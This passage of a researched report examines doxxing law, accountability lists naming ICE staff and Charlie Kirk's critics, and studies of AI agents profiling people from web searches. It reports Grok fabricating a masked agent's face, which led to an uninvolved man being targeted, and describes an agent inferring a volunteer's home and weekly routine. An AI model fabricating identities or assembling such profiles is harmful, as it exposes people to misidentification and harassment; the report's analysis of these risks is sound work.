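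The Court ruled that Google was responsible for its own use of the data. Under the EU's data protection directive, "processing" personal data included collecting and combining it, even if someone had already published it. A search for a name produces a structured overview of a person's life, connecting facts that would otherwise be very difficult to connect. The Court therefore thought that appearing in the results could intrude on someone's privacy more than the original page did.

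Google had to remove the links from searches for Costeja González's name if the information was no longer relevant, even though the newspaper had published it lawfully and could keep it online. He didn't have to prove that the links had harmed him. The Court held that a person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding such information by searching for that person's name, but may not if the person has a role in public life. In his case, it gave weight to how sensitive the notices were and to the 16 years since their publication.

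This reasoning fits the pharmacy list well, because the viewer did by hand roughly what Google does automatically. But a call-out is recent, so the assistant could not rely on the passage of time as Costeja González did. Other customers may also have a legitimate interest in the call-out.

### Finland's tax lists

Finland lets the public look up other people's taxable income at local tax offices. In 2002, the newspaper Veropörssi published the names, incomes and net assets of about 1.2 million people, roughly a third of the country's taxpayers. Its lists were alphabetical and sorted by municipality and income bracket. The publisher and a partner company then started a service that let people get someone's tax details by texting that person's name to a number. Finnish authorities eventually banned the companies from processing tax data in this way and on this scale.

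The companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), the court found by 15 votes to 2 that the ban had not violated the companies' freedom of expression (IE-Forum, 2017).

The Court said that privacy is at stake when someone compiles data on a particular person, or publishes it to a degree "beyond that normally foreseeable". Even neutral facts can engage the right to privacy when somebody collects and spreads them together. The companies had argued that publishing the data could not violate anyone's privacy because it was so readily available. Finland had made tax data public, but people had to consult it at a tax office, and journalists who wanted digital copies had to say that they wouldn't publish it as a list. The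 companies got around these safeguards by paying people to copy the records by hand.

The judges distinguished gathering the data from publishing it. Finnish courts had let the companies collect as much as they liked for journalistic purposes, since restricting research could amount to deciding in advance what the press may print. But the judges held that publishing the raw data without analysis did not contribute to a public debate. The companies had also claimed that open tax records help citizens catch one another evading tax, and that the authorities received 15,000 reports of suspected evasion in 2015. The Court found no evidence that Finland had opened the records for this purpose. Finland's main aim had been to let people monitor the government.

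Dirk Voorhoof, a media lawyer, considers the Court's interpretation of journalism narrow (Voorhoof (2017), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*). The European Information Society Institute, which intervened in the case, had warned that removing protection from published databases would endanger data journalism, whose sole purpose can be to make existing information easier to use. This objection is serious because a searchable database of politicians' expenses may contain no commentary and still be excellent journalism. The Court could reply that few of the 1.2 million people in this case were public figures, and that most had low incomes.

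The Court allowed Finland considerable freedom to strike its own balance and decided only that this ban was acceptable, so the judgment does not require other countries to ban such lists.

### Doxxing statutes

Since 2021, several countries have made doxxing a specific offence. None of the laws below exempts information just because it was already public, so in this respect they are stricter than YouTube's rules or Meta's old ones. They differ mainly in what someone who publishes the information must intend or risk causing.

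| Law | What it covers | Intent or risk | Maximum penalty | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Criminal Code, section 126a (2021) | Publicly spreading someone's personal data | Suited, and by the circumstances intended, to expose the person or someone close to them to a serious crime or certain other offences, such as assault | 2 years in prison; 3 if the data were not generally accessible | Exempts reporting on current events |
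| Netherlands: Criminal Code, article 285d (2024) | Obtaining, spreading or providing identifying data | Purpose of frightening the person, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work | 2 years; more for some targets, such as journalists and police officers | Protected mainly by the need to prove a hostile purpose |
| Hong Kong: Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, section 64 (amended 2021) | Disclosing personal data without consent | Intent to cause harm, including harassment, to the person or their family, or recklessness about it | 2 years; 5 if harm results | Defence for news activity reasonably believed to be in the public interest |
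| Australia: Criminal Code, sections 474.17C and 474.17D (2024) | Publishing data online that lets others identify, contact or locate someone | Done in a way that reasonable people would consider menacing or harassing | 6 years; 7 for targeting people over a group characteristic, such as race or religion | No specific defence |
| California: Penal Code, section 653.2 | Distributing identifying information electronically without consent | Intent to make the person fear for their safety, and the purpose of imminently causing harassment or injury by others | 1 year in jail and a $1,000 fine | No specific defence |
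| Texas: Penal Code, section 42.074 (2023) | Posting a home address or phone number on a public website | Intent to cause harm, or a threat of harm, to the person or their household | 180 days in jail; 1 year if someone is injured | No specific defence |
| Washington State: Revised Code, section 4.24.792 (2023) | Publishing identifying information without consent | Intent, knowledge or recklessness about its use to harm the person, plus actual harm | No prison; the victim can sue for damages | Excludes constitutionally protected activity |

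Germany and Washington State both address public information explicitly. Spreading an address from a public register is still a crime in Germany, but legislators set a lower sentence when the information is already public. Washington goes further and doesn't allow the defence that the information was already public or that anyone could have found it through research.

None of these laws makes the number of items an element of the offence, so posting a single address can be enough if the person has the necessary intent, and even a long file is not an offence without it. A judge could presumably treat a long file as evidence of intent. The Dutch offence comes closest to covering compilation because it includes obtaining data. In theory, the police could charge someone who had gathered a target's details to frighten her but had not yet posted them, though that purpose would be difficult to prove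 unless he had told somebody.

The journalism provisions also differ in whom they protect. A general defence for reporting may help a citizen who films an event and explains it, but Hong Kong's defence applies only if the disclosure is made solely for a news activity. Where there is no specific defence, as in Australia, a reporter has to argue that reasonable people wouldn't consider the report menacing or harassing. That should be easy for an ordinary news story, but harder for an exposé that its subject experiences as harassment.

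### The First Amendment

American legislators have less freedom than European ones because the First Amendment strongly protects people who publish true information they obtained lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's full name, which a trainee reporter had copied from a report in a police press room. A jury awarded her $100,000 under a Florida law against publishing such names. The Supreme Court overturned the award three months after its ruling on rap sheets.

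The Court applied a test from an earlier case about the Daily Mail, a West Virginia newspaper. A state may punish someone for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only if the punishment serves an interest "of the highest order". Together, the two 1989 decisions mean that the government can often refuse to release a compilation but can rarely punish people for repeating what it has released.

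The test leaves some room for privacy laws. A shop worker's address in itself is hardly a matter of public significance, and a court might decide that protecting people from violence is important enough to justify such a law. But a call-out can change how a court sees an address. In 2016, a California blogger who called himself Publius compiled the home addresses and phone numbers of 40 state legislators who had voted for gun control. The state had the post taken down under a law that let officials demand the removal of their addresses. In *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017), a federal judge found that the takedown probably violated the First Amendment, partly because the addresses were already public and he had posted them in political protest.

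Victims can also sue for public disclosure of private facts, but under the standard legal summary quoted in the Supreme Court's rap-sheet opinion, no one is liable for publicising what is on public record. The assistant's address is in a county register, so this claim would very likely fail.

### Daniel's Law

New Jersey's Daniel's Law is a closely watched test of how far an American state can restrict the publication of addresses. In 2020, a disgruntled lawyer found Judge Esther Salas's home address online, went there, killed her son Daniel and critically wounded her husband. The state responded with a law protecting current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and close relatives who live with them. As the Third Circuit explained in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), a protected person can send a written notice to anyone who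 discloses their home address or unpublished phone number online. A recipient who is still disclosing it more than ten business days later owes at least $1,000 per violation. Listing the information in a database counts as disclosure even if nobody looks it up.

Daniel's Law applies only after a protected person complains, but it then covers an address even if it is in a public register, regardless of why the recipient of the complaint published it. This makes the law much stricter about intent than the doxxing statutes, though it protects far fewer people.

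About 19,000 people have assigned their claims to the company Atlas Data Privacy, which sends notices for them and shares any damages with them. Atlas has sued many data brokers, property websites and marketing firms. The defendants argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and punishes them even if they are not at fault. In 2024, a federal district judge upheld the law by interpreting it to require negligence. He reasoned that liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional and might produce absurd results if, for instance, a natural disaster made a company miss the deadline.

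The defendants appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Atlas Data Privacy (2025) argued in its brief that the Daily Mail test should govern privacy laws, whether or not they single out speech by its content. The Attorney General of New Jersey (2025) added that laws protecting privacy at home had long coexisted with the First Amendment, and that most of the affected speech was commercial, which the Constitution protects less. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, also urged the court to uphold the law.

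The Third Circuit saw a risk that companies with only ten business days to respond might remove more information than the law requires. But it also thought the law might be a rare one that deters little other speech, because whether something is a protected person's address is clear and objective. The judges thought the outcome might depend on whether the law required fault, so in September 2025 they referred that question to New Jersey's highest court.

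In August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court held unanimously in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that Daniel's Law does not require proof of negligence, at least for actual damages. Legislators had included a negligence requirement in 2020 but removed it in 2022, and the court declined to restore it. The court left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

Atlas no longer has to prove that the companies were careless, but it can no longer rely on the interpretation that the district judge used to uphold the law. First Amendment experts told Law360 that the ruling had probably doomed the law (Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*). Ronald Chen, a law professor at Rutgers, thought the Third Circuit was now more likely to strike it down, according to Mondaq's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*.

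They may be right, but the defendants haven't won yet. They accept that the law serves compelling interests, and a company that ignores a written notice for ten business days is usually at least careless, whatever the law requires Atlas to prove. In April 2026, a federal court also rejected a narrower challenge, upholding the law as applied to political fundraising organisations even though it regulated political speech (Bloomberg Law, *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). On 18 September, the Third Circuit was still considering the main challenge and refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the meantime (Baranauckas, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*, 2026).

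If the Third Circuit strikes down Daniel's Law for imposing liability without fault, laws like those of Texas and California could survive, because they require intent.

### The pharmacy list in court

In the United States, the assistant would probably have no good claim against the viewer. Daniel's Law doesn't cover her unless she lives with a close relative who is covered, such as a police officer. A Texas prosecutor could charge the viewer only for posting her address, and would have to prove that he wanted her harmed. California's offence requires even more, including that he intended to cause imminent harassment or injury. She would have a better chance in Washington, where recklessness is enough and he couldn't defend himself by pointing to the county register. But she would have to show that his post harmed her, and he would argue that he was contributing to a public discussion about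 discrimination.

He would be in more trouble in Hong Kong. He posted her address under a video that had made thousands of people angry, so a prosecutor could argue that he knew she might be harassed and unreasonably took the risk. The law also protects her sister, whose details he published without consent. An Australian court would ask how reasonable people would regard the post in all the circumstances, and the accusation above the list would count against him even though somebody else wrote it.

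German and Dutch prosecutors would find the case harder. In Germany, the circumstances must show that he meant to expose her to a crime, and complaints to her manager are not crimes. In the Netherlands, prosecutors would have to prove that he wanted to frighten her, cause her serious nuisance or seriously hinder her work. He might say he only wanted the pharmacy to investigate, which could explain why he posted her name and branch, but not why he included her home, her sister and her dance class.

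If they lived in the EU, data protection law might help her more than criminal law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which in 2018 replaced the directive behind the Google case, also counts collecting and combining data as processing. Its exemption for purely personal activities would probably cover a list he kept to himself but not one he posted for thousands of strangers. He would need a lawful reason for publishing each item. She could ask him to delete the items, or complain to a regulator, without proving that he meant her harm.

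The viewer's best defence would be journalism, which EU judges have interpreted broadly enough to include people outside the media. But his post lists five facts without comment. Although that makes his intent hard to prove in a criminal court, it would weaken this defence, because the European Court of Human Rights held it against the Finnish companies that they had published raw data without analysis.

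## When is compiling public information about someone legitimate accountability?

The viewer who posted the pharmacy assistant's details might lose in court and still believe he did the right thing. People who publish such lists usually say they are holding someone to account, and sometimes they are. A compilation is easiest to defend when it identifies someone who acted in a public role and includes only information relevant to the accusation. It is much harder to defend if it includes a home address or relatives, or if the compiler may have the wrong person. In recent years American activists have listed immigration agents, and others have listed people who mocked or criticised the murdered conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Both kinds of list are hard to accept or reject as a whole.

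### The case for exposure

Institutions act through people, so when a government agency detains someone, particular officers decide how much force to use. A detainee who doesn't know who those officers were will struggle to complain about them, which is one reason police officers wear badge numbers. Lucy Parsons Labs, a Chicago group that campaigns for police transparency, quotes the police chief of Hartford, Connecticut, who thought the public should be able to easily identify any officer who isn't undercover.

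Anonymity can shield abuse even if most people who use it have honest reasons. Telegraph India's *Viral European website names US immigration agents, puts ICE secrecy under scrutiny* describes how federal agents increasingly wore masks during immigration raids, often without visible name tags, so people sometimes couldn't tell which agency they came from. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees immigration enforcement, says masks protect agents from violence. That may be true, but masks also make it harder to identify an agent who beats someone.

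Formal remedies are weakest when the misconduct is official policy, because a supervisor is unlikely to discipline officers for following his orders. Publicity may then be the only sanction left. Dominick Skinner, who runs a website that names immigration agents, wants the public to boycott them, which people can do only if they know whom to avoid. He compares such a boycott to the 19th-century Irish campaigns against landlords that gave boycotts their name in The Irish Times' *Irish man risks US retaliation for unmasking thousands of Ice officers online* (2026).

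Supporters of punishing Kirk's critics make a similar argument about employers. Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025) reports their view that teachers, doctors and others in positions of public trust should meet high standards, and that freedom of speech is not freedom from consequences. Parents may reasonably want to know if their child's teacher celebrates a murder, and the school can't investigate until somebody tells it. Anyone who accepts this argument should also accept it when the teacher shares their politics.

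### Sam Lavigne's database

In June 2018, the United States was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. Sam Lavigne, an artist and programmer in New York, wrote a script that downloaded the LinkedIn profiles of people who said they worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Vice's *This Programmer Scraped LinkedIn to Find People Who Work at ICE*, he found 1,595. His database gave their names, photographs, education, work history and general location, but no street addresses or phone numbers. He put the database and the script on GitHub and explained the project on Medium.

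Lavigne told Vice that nobody at any level seemed willing to take responsibility for the separations, so he wanted to learn about the individuals carrying them out. He also argued, in a Medium post quoted in Gizmodo's *Medium, Github, and Twitter Are Shutting Down Accounts*, that internet companies use data to spy on people, and that people can sometimes use the same platforms to investigate the powerful without waiting for a leaker like Edward Snowden. He admitted that he did not know exactly what anyone should do with the data, but hoped that researchers, journalists and activists would find it useful.

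GitHub and Medium removed Lavigne's work within hours. GitHub cited its policies on doxxing, harassment and privacy, and Medium cited its clause on aggregating public information. Twitter suspended an account the programmer Russel Neiss had set up to tweet entries from the database. GitHub also disabled other users' copies, including one that a journalist at Vice had made for reporting. LinkedIn objected to Lavigne's use of its members' data but said it had not asked for the removals.

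Lavigne's defenders at Lucy Parsons Labs replied that ICE is a public agency whose staff act as government officials. They used Jeong's narrow definition of doxxing and pointed out that Lavigne had collected only work-related information that the employees had chosen to share. This is a good defence of naming the officers who separated families, but it is less convincing for the whole database, because some of the people in it appeared to do administrative work. Lavigne accused the agency of something terrible without showing how each of the 1,595 people listed was involved.

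Lavigne accepted that it was fair to ask whether the database was doxxing, but he thought the information was already out there and that people who wanted to harass someone would do so anyway. He underestimated how much effort a ready-made list saves. The Daily Signal's *Antifa Spreads List of ICE Agents Compiled Using LinkedIn* (2018) reported that an antifascist Twitter account was soon linking to an archived copy, so the list's audience already went beyond the researchers and journalists he had in mind. However, the reported threats of violence were against Lavigne himself, in tweets that Vice found after he published the list.

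Two days after the removals, WikiLeaks published a searchable database called ICEPatrol. It said that GitHub and Medium had "censored" the dataset, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The database covered almost six times as many people as the list Lavigne had described. Washington Examiner's *WikiLeaks publishes database showing personal data of ICE employees* (2018) put the total at more than 9,000 current and former employees, including interns, legal assistants and IT workers. WikiLeaks also gave accountability as its reason, but that reason is hard to apply to a former intern.

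### Naming immigration agents in 2025 and 2026

Skinner, an Irishman living in the Netherlands, started the website ICE List in June 2025. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had threatened to arrest Americans who identified ICE agents, and he invited people to send him the names instead. About 500 volunteers now help him check tips from the public.

He defends the site much as Lavigne's supporters defended the database. "All we do is amplify already publicly available information," he said in an interview quoted by Telegraph India, adding that his team had identified over 90% of the people listed through information those people had published themselves. He also said that the site leaves out home addresses and phone numbers. Much of his case for the site's legitimacy depends on that claim, but The Irish Times reported that some profiles include both.

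Some of Skinner's sources were not public. Hotel staff sent him guest lists, and bar workers passed on names from agents' identity cards. Guests give a hotel their names to get a room, so under contextual integrity, staff break a norm by sending Skinner the list, whether or not he publishes it. After an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, someone also leaked him the details of about 4,500 DHS employees. A leak may be justified if it exposes serious wrongdoing, but not on the grounds that everything was already public.

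DHS argues that naming agents endangers them and their families. In *Personal information of 4,500 ICE and Border Patrol agents leaked online*, Bedigan reports that DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said assaults on officers had risen by 1,300% and death threats by 8,000%. These percentages mean little without the underlying numbers, and they don't show that lists caused the increase. The specific incidents DHS has described are more persuasive. Cybernews' *Hackers doxx hundreds of ICE, DHS agents* reports that someone told a Texas officer's spouse by phone that they hoped the couple's children would "get deported by accident". It also reports that a grand jury indicted three women whom DHS accused of following an agent home, livestreaming the pursuit and posting his address on Instagram.

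Meta let people share links to ICE List for more than six months before it blocked the links on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in January 2026. It cited its rules on personally identifiable information, according to TheWrap's *Meta Blocks Instagram and Facebook Users From Posting ‘ICE List’*. If the site does contain home addresses, Meta had a good reason to act under its own rules. But blocking the whole site also stopped people from sharing entries that gave only a supervisor's name and job.

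Bluesky, another social network, took a similar step later in 2026 when it blocked links to the site of DDoSecrets, a transparency group. DDoSecrets had published records of more than 41,000 employees and contractors that hackers took from a DHS login system. The group replied that the records contained work contacts and no home addresses, according to UA.News' *Bluesky blocks links to site with DHS data*. In CyberScoop's *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*, Ryan Shapiro, who runs another transparency group, said contact details help researchers write freedom of information requests specific enough to succeed. That benefits the public, but it doesn't require publishing every employee's details.

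### The lists of Charlie Kirk's critics

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, at an event in Utah. Within hours, anonymous organisers launched a website called Expose Charlie's Murderers, which listed people who had supposedly celebrated his death, along with their employers and locations. Washington Examiner's *Website ‘Charlie’s Murderers’ exposes Kirk’s posthumous critics* quotes the site's description of itself as a "lawful data aggregator of publicly available information", which is almost exactly Skinner's defence. The organisers denied doxxing anyone but advertised the "largest firing operation in history".

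Other activists compiled information on social media. *People are losing jobs due to social media posts about Charlie Kirk* (Huo, Joffe-Block and Nguyen, 2025) quotes the influencer Joey Mannarino telling his followers that if a profile had a picture but no name, they should run a reverse image search, match the result to a LinkedIn profile and call the employer. RNZ (2025) noted that the campaigns also exposed posts from people with few followers and no public role.

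Reuters found that employers and officials had fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined more than 600 people. Some had plainly celebrated Kirk's death, such as a Virginia teacher who hoped he had "suffered through all of it". But Joshua Bregy, a climate scientist at Clemson University, had shared a post that said nobody should be gunned down and then criticised Kirk's rhetoric. Clemson first promised to protect free speech, but fired him after state politicians threatened its funding. Bregy is suing to get his job back.

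In Axios' *Thousands flagged online for cheering Charlie Kirk's death* (2025), Jacob Mchangama, who runs a free-speech think tank, says it is perfectly legitimate to criticise someone harshly for callous remarks about the killing. He objects to a searchable database that seems intended to punish people for saying things its organisers dislike. Critics need to quote a remark, but they don't need an index of employers unless they are seeking a punishment.

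The government's role also weakens the accountability argument for exposing Kirk's critics. Exposure is easiest to justify when powerful people have escaped ordinary scrutiny, but few of these critics had much power, and senior officials were helping to expose them. Vice President JD Vance urged listeners to call the critics' employers, and the State Department revoked six foreigners' visas. The writers' organisation PEN America found the officials' involvement especially concerning. ICE List, by contrast, exposes people who work for the government, which supports Skinner's claim to be scrutinising power but doesn't establish that he has treated each person on his list fairly.

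Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a law against publicly identifying ICE agents, and a few months later shared a Tennessee assistant dean's post about Kirk and called for her removal. Blackburn could argue that agents face more danger than deans, but she would still need to explain why someone with the power to arrest people should be harder to identify than someone without it. People who defend ICE List and condemn the Kirk lists also need to explain why they treat the two differently, particularly if their only defence of ICE List is that the information was public.

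### The wrong person

Somebody put a photograph of Cindy Rehberg, an associate principal at a primary school in Elkhorn, Wisconsin, beneath another person's critical comments about Charlie Kirk. Rehberg had said nothing unkind about Kirk, but the conservative activist Ryan Fournier shared the result with nearly a million followers. Over the weekend, callers left the school district more than 800 voicemails, some of them threatening, and also called her husband's business. About 100 pupils stayed away on Monday, according to TMJ4's *Elkhorn associate principal speaks out after false Charlie Kirk post spreads online*.

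The district traced the comments to someone who didn't work there. Fournier retracted his accusation on Sunday night, without apologising, and asked people to send more evidence with future tips. Rehberg thought five minutes of research would have prevented the episode.

Ali Nasrati, an IT specialist at a Walmart in Virginia, says that an impostor used his photographs to create an X account celebrating Kirk's killer. A popular account shared the posts along with his name and workplace. Strangers then texted him his home address and his mother's name with the message "we're on our way", and Walmart suspended him. Roytburg (2025), in *A Muslim Walmart worker says he was impersonated*, reports that X found no violation by the account that named him.

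This fits X's policy of not treating names and workplaces as private. Six months earlier, however, X had frozen the account of the hacker magazine 2600 for sharing names and government email addresses from the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk was then running. 2600 (2025) argued that agencies normally publish staff directories and accused Musk of a conflict of interest. X could reply that these email addresses were not public. Even so, its decisions gave more protection to officials' work email addresses than to a private person facing an accusation that he says an impostor invented.

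Opponents of ICE have also named the wrong man. The agent who shot Renee Good wore a mask in the videos, so X users asked the AI chatbot Grok to "unmask" him. Grok produced a face, but experts warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that such tools tend to invent facial details. People attached the name Steve Grove to the image. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the images were AI-made fakes and did not show Steve Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. Grove told a local newspaper that he doesn't work for ICE and isn't in Minnesota, but Gizmodo reported that messages had already flooded his Facebook account.

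Compiling information about someone isn't legitimate accountability if the accusation is false, even if the person is correctly identified. Maths teachers at an Arizona high school wore bloodstained T-shirts reading "problem solved" for Halloween in 2025. A Turning Point employee wrongly claimed that they were mocking Charlie Kirk's murder, and the teachers received death threats, according to KJZZ (2025).

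Nobody knows how common such errors are. Reuters found at least five cases in which people were blamed for someone else's comments about Kirk. Dividing five by the 600 people punished would not give the error rate, because activists accused far more people than employers punished, and some of those wrongly accused probably never spoke to a reporter.

### Punishment without a limit

Each caller in a call-out may think that one angry call is a fair response, but nobody hears the target's side first or decides when the target has had enough, as a court would. One of Kirk's critics told Reuters they received a call every minute for a whole day, which would be more than 1,400 calls. At least two others planned to sell their homes.

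Defenders of exposure can reply that it often starts a formal process instead of replacing one, since an employer can investigate before acting. The Clemson case shows how outside pressure can distort that process. People can challenge a dismissal in court, and at least two of the 19 or more lawsuits over comments about Kirk had succeeded when Reuters published its investigation. But a lawsuit takes time and money, and it can't undo the phone calls already made.

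Relatives have even less protection, because nobody has accused them of anything. Rehberg's husband and Nasrati's mother had nothing to do with Kirk, and the Texas officer's children had nothing to do with immigration policy.

The record also outlasts the campaign. Expose Charlie's Murderers went offline after raising more than $30,000 in cryptocurrency, but Lubin found in *Website that promised to unmask Charlie Kirk critics took thousands* that people could still read it in an online archive. Skinner has removed five entries from ICE List because they were wrong or the person had left the agency, but he can't remove them from any copies other people have made.

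### Five criteria

These cases suggest five things to check before publishing a compilation:

- Public role: does the person hold public power, or a position of trust connected with the accusation?
- Relevance: does each item help readers understand or assess the accusation?
- Certainty: how strong is the evidence that this is the right person, and that they did it?
- Audience: will the information reach people who can investigate, or mainly people who want to punish?
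- Home and family: does the compilation help anyone find where the person lives, or reach their relatives?

| Criterion | Lavigne's database | ICE List | Expose Charlie's Murderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public role | Public agency staff, some apparently administrative | Mostly immigration agents | Public employees and private individuals |
| Relevance | Jobs relevant; education mostly not | Jobs relevant | Posts relevant; employers only sometimes |
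| Certainty | Staff described their own jobs | Volunteers check tips, sometimes with facial recognition | Relied on public submissions; at least one person disputes her listing |
| Audience | Anyone, though meant for researchers, journalists and activists | The public, for a boycott | People seeking dismissals |
| Home and family | General location only | Accounts conflict about addresses | General location; no home addresses reported |

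The first two criteria favour the lists of ICE staff, at least for officers who carry out arrests, because their job is what the compilers object to. For most of Kirk's critics, the employer was merely a way to punish them. The exceptions are people whose remarks cast doubt on how they would do their jobs, such as a police officer who says that some victims don't deserve help. Supporters of the firings would extend this to any teacher who celebrates a killing. The criteria can't settle this disagreement about what teachers owe the public.

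They are more useful for judging individual items. The Oversight Board doubted that Meta could tell worthy targets of protest from unworthy ones, but a moderator doesn't need to take a side on immigration to see that an agent's home address reveals nothing about an arrest. Details about a person's home and family should therefore almost always be off limits, except when the accusation is about the house itself. Certainty about the person's identity should also be required, since no public interest justifies punishing Cindy Rehberg for a stranger's comments.

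Judging intent is less promising. Jared Colton, an ethics professor quoted by Gizmodo, observed that anyone can claim to be acting for the greater good. Skinner and the organisers of the Kirk site all made that claim.

### Applying the criteria to the pharmacy assistant

The assistant has a limited public role. She can refuse to serve someone, which matters if that person needs medicine, but she has no power to detain anyone, and her employer can investigate her.

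As with contextual integrity, her address and details about her sister and dance class don't belong beneath the accusation, and naming her is a closer case. The staff photograph is good evidence that the viewer found the right woman, but he has much weaker evidence that she discriminated. Naming her branch is easier to justify, because other customers may want to avoid it or report similar treatment.

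The customer could have sent the clip to the pharmacy's manager, who would recognise her without help from the internet. In another case from the Reuters investigation, somebody filmed an Office Depot employee in Michigan refusing to print a poster in Kirk's memory. The company condemned the refusal and said that the person no longer worked there, although Reuters couldn't establish the employee's identity. The company didn't need a public file on the employee to act, whether or not the employee deserved to lose the job.

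If the manager ignored the complaint, the customer would have a better reason to publish the clip and name the branch. If several customers then described the same treatment by the same assistant, and the company still did nothing, even naming her might be justified. The viewer skipped all of these steps. If she later turned out to have refused to fill a forged prescription, the customer could delete his video, but strangers would still know where she lived.

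## What can AI assistants with web search compile about a person?

The viewer took an evening to find five facts about the pharmacy assistant. A research-capable assistant, an AI model that can search the web, read pages and combine the results into one answer, could probably find them in minutes. In the most relevant study, a purpose-built system collected dozens of facts about each person, starting from a name and an employer. More than 90% of the facts were correct in its best runs, and one version cost less than $3 per person. But many of the people it profiled were academics, who are unusually easy to look up, and several off-the-shelf AI products got almost everything wrong.

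Researchers have tested two tasks: naming the unknown author of a forum account or an anonymised interview, and building a record of somebody whose name the searcher already has. A call-out usually involves the second task, because a colleague or a staff page often supplies the name early on. None of the studies below started from a face in a video, which was all the customer's audience had.

### Starting from a name

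*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an AI model can learn about someone into three tiers. The first is information that a page states outright, such as an email address. The second is what a reader can infer from a single source. For example, a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne. The third is what a reader can infer only by combining several sources, which is the mosaic effect.

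To measure all three, the researchers built an agent called IcebergExplorer, which can run on different companies' models. Given a person's full name and main affiliation, it searches the web, reads promising pages, and uses what it learns to choose its next searches. It can also examine photographs and correct or delete its earlier entries.

The team randomly chose the first 30 subjects from the first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference, and emailed them to ask for their consent. They wanted people with plenty of accurate public information, partly to test something close to the worst case and partly because academic records are easier to check. Two annotators verified the facts by hand. Both labelled the same 30% or so of the sample, and they agreed on more than 95% of that part.

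| Who did the research | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Perplexity, an AI search engine | 11 | 53% | 15 seconds |
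| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning | 17 | 4% | 37 seconds |
| Meta AI's deep research mode | 18 | 1% | 7 minutes |
| Human analysts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's headline claim of over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3 combines results from different runs. The $3 price is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o took five minutes but refused to profile nine of the 30 people. The claim isn't badly misleading, since every version was quick and probably inexpensive, but the paper doesn't show a single run that achieved all three results for all 30 people.

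The human analysts were three computer science PhD students, whose results the team averaged. They found far fewer facts than the agent but made no mistakes, and they were slightly faster than the Gemini version. The agent's higher count may exaggerate how much more it learned, because the annotators split findings into the smallest facts they could verify, and a person taking notes might reasonably record only the important ones. The students also weren't professional investigators, so the test doesn't show that the agent would beat a good one.

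Even at 93% accuracy, Gemini produced about seven false claims per person, and GPT-4.1 produced about 21. In a call-out, one of those claims could be somebody else's address.

The agent mostly found mundane facts, most often about people's accomplishments and their other online profiles. Many of these came from universities, academic publishers and LinkedIn. It also identified relatives, friends and colleagues, and was correct about 94% of the time on average across the four models, compared with 87% for locations. The location category included anything from a current city to a home address, so we can't tell how often the agent found the street address that an angry stranger would want. It found very little about health or money.

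In *When LLMs Go Online*, an older study that also started from names, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) had web-enabled models collect the contact details of computer science professors. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey of AI and security, reports that the models were 95.9% accurate for email addresses and 71.4% for phone numbers. Professors tend to publish their email addresses, so other people's may be harder to find.

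### What volunteers found out about themselves

Chen and colleagues then ran the agent on 30 volunteers with a wider range of ages and occupations, and each volunteer checked every item about themselves. With GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 items per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This is better evidence than the first test because people know where they live and who their friends are, while an annotator has to rely on web pages. The sample still wasn't a cross-section of the public, since about half of the study's main participants were scholars.

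One volunteer had posted about cafés near their workplace, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. None of the posts was sensitive on its own. From the places and times, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, where the family home was and roughly how well off they were. The volunteer confirmed all this and was deeply shocked. Someone could use the same kind of inference to work out from the pharmacy assistant's dance timetable when her house will be empty, but here the agent made the inference without a person having to think of it.

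Three-quarters of the volunteers learned that someone had published information about them without their consent. The researchers used the agent's reports to help volunteers file erasure requests, and got some of the original pages and their copies removed.

In a separate survey, researchers asked 60 people how invasive each tier would feel in six situations, such as dating, online gaming or communication between neighbours. Respondents considered aggregated information the most invasive and stated information the least. But when asked whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data invades that person's privacy, they gave answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion".

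Chen and colleagues argue that this supports contextual integrity, because calling data "public" or "private" doesn't capture what bothers people. That is a fair reading, but it may also be that many people dislike the result without believing anyone did wrong. The respondents came from academic mailing lists and networks, and most said they were familiar with AI models, so opinion might divide differently among other people.

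### Off-the-shelf assistants

The tools in the lower half of the table are closer to what an ordinary viewer would have used. Apart from GPT-4o, the commercial products did badly. Meta AI's deep research mode produced more facts than the human analysts, but only about one in a hundred was correct. A fact counted as correct only if it was true and the source clearly tied it to the right person. The products may therefore have invented things or described other people with the same name, but the paper doesn't say which.

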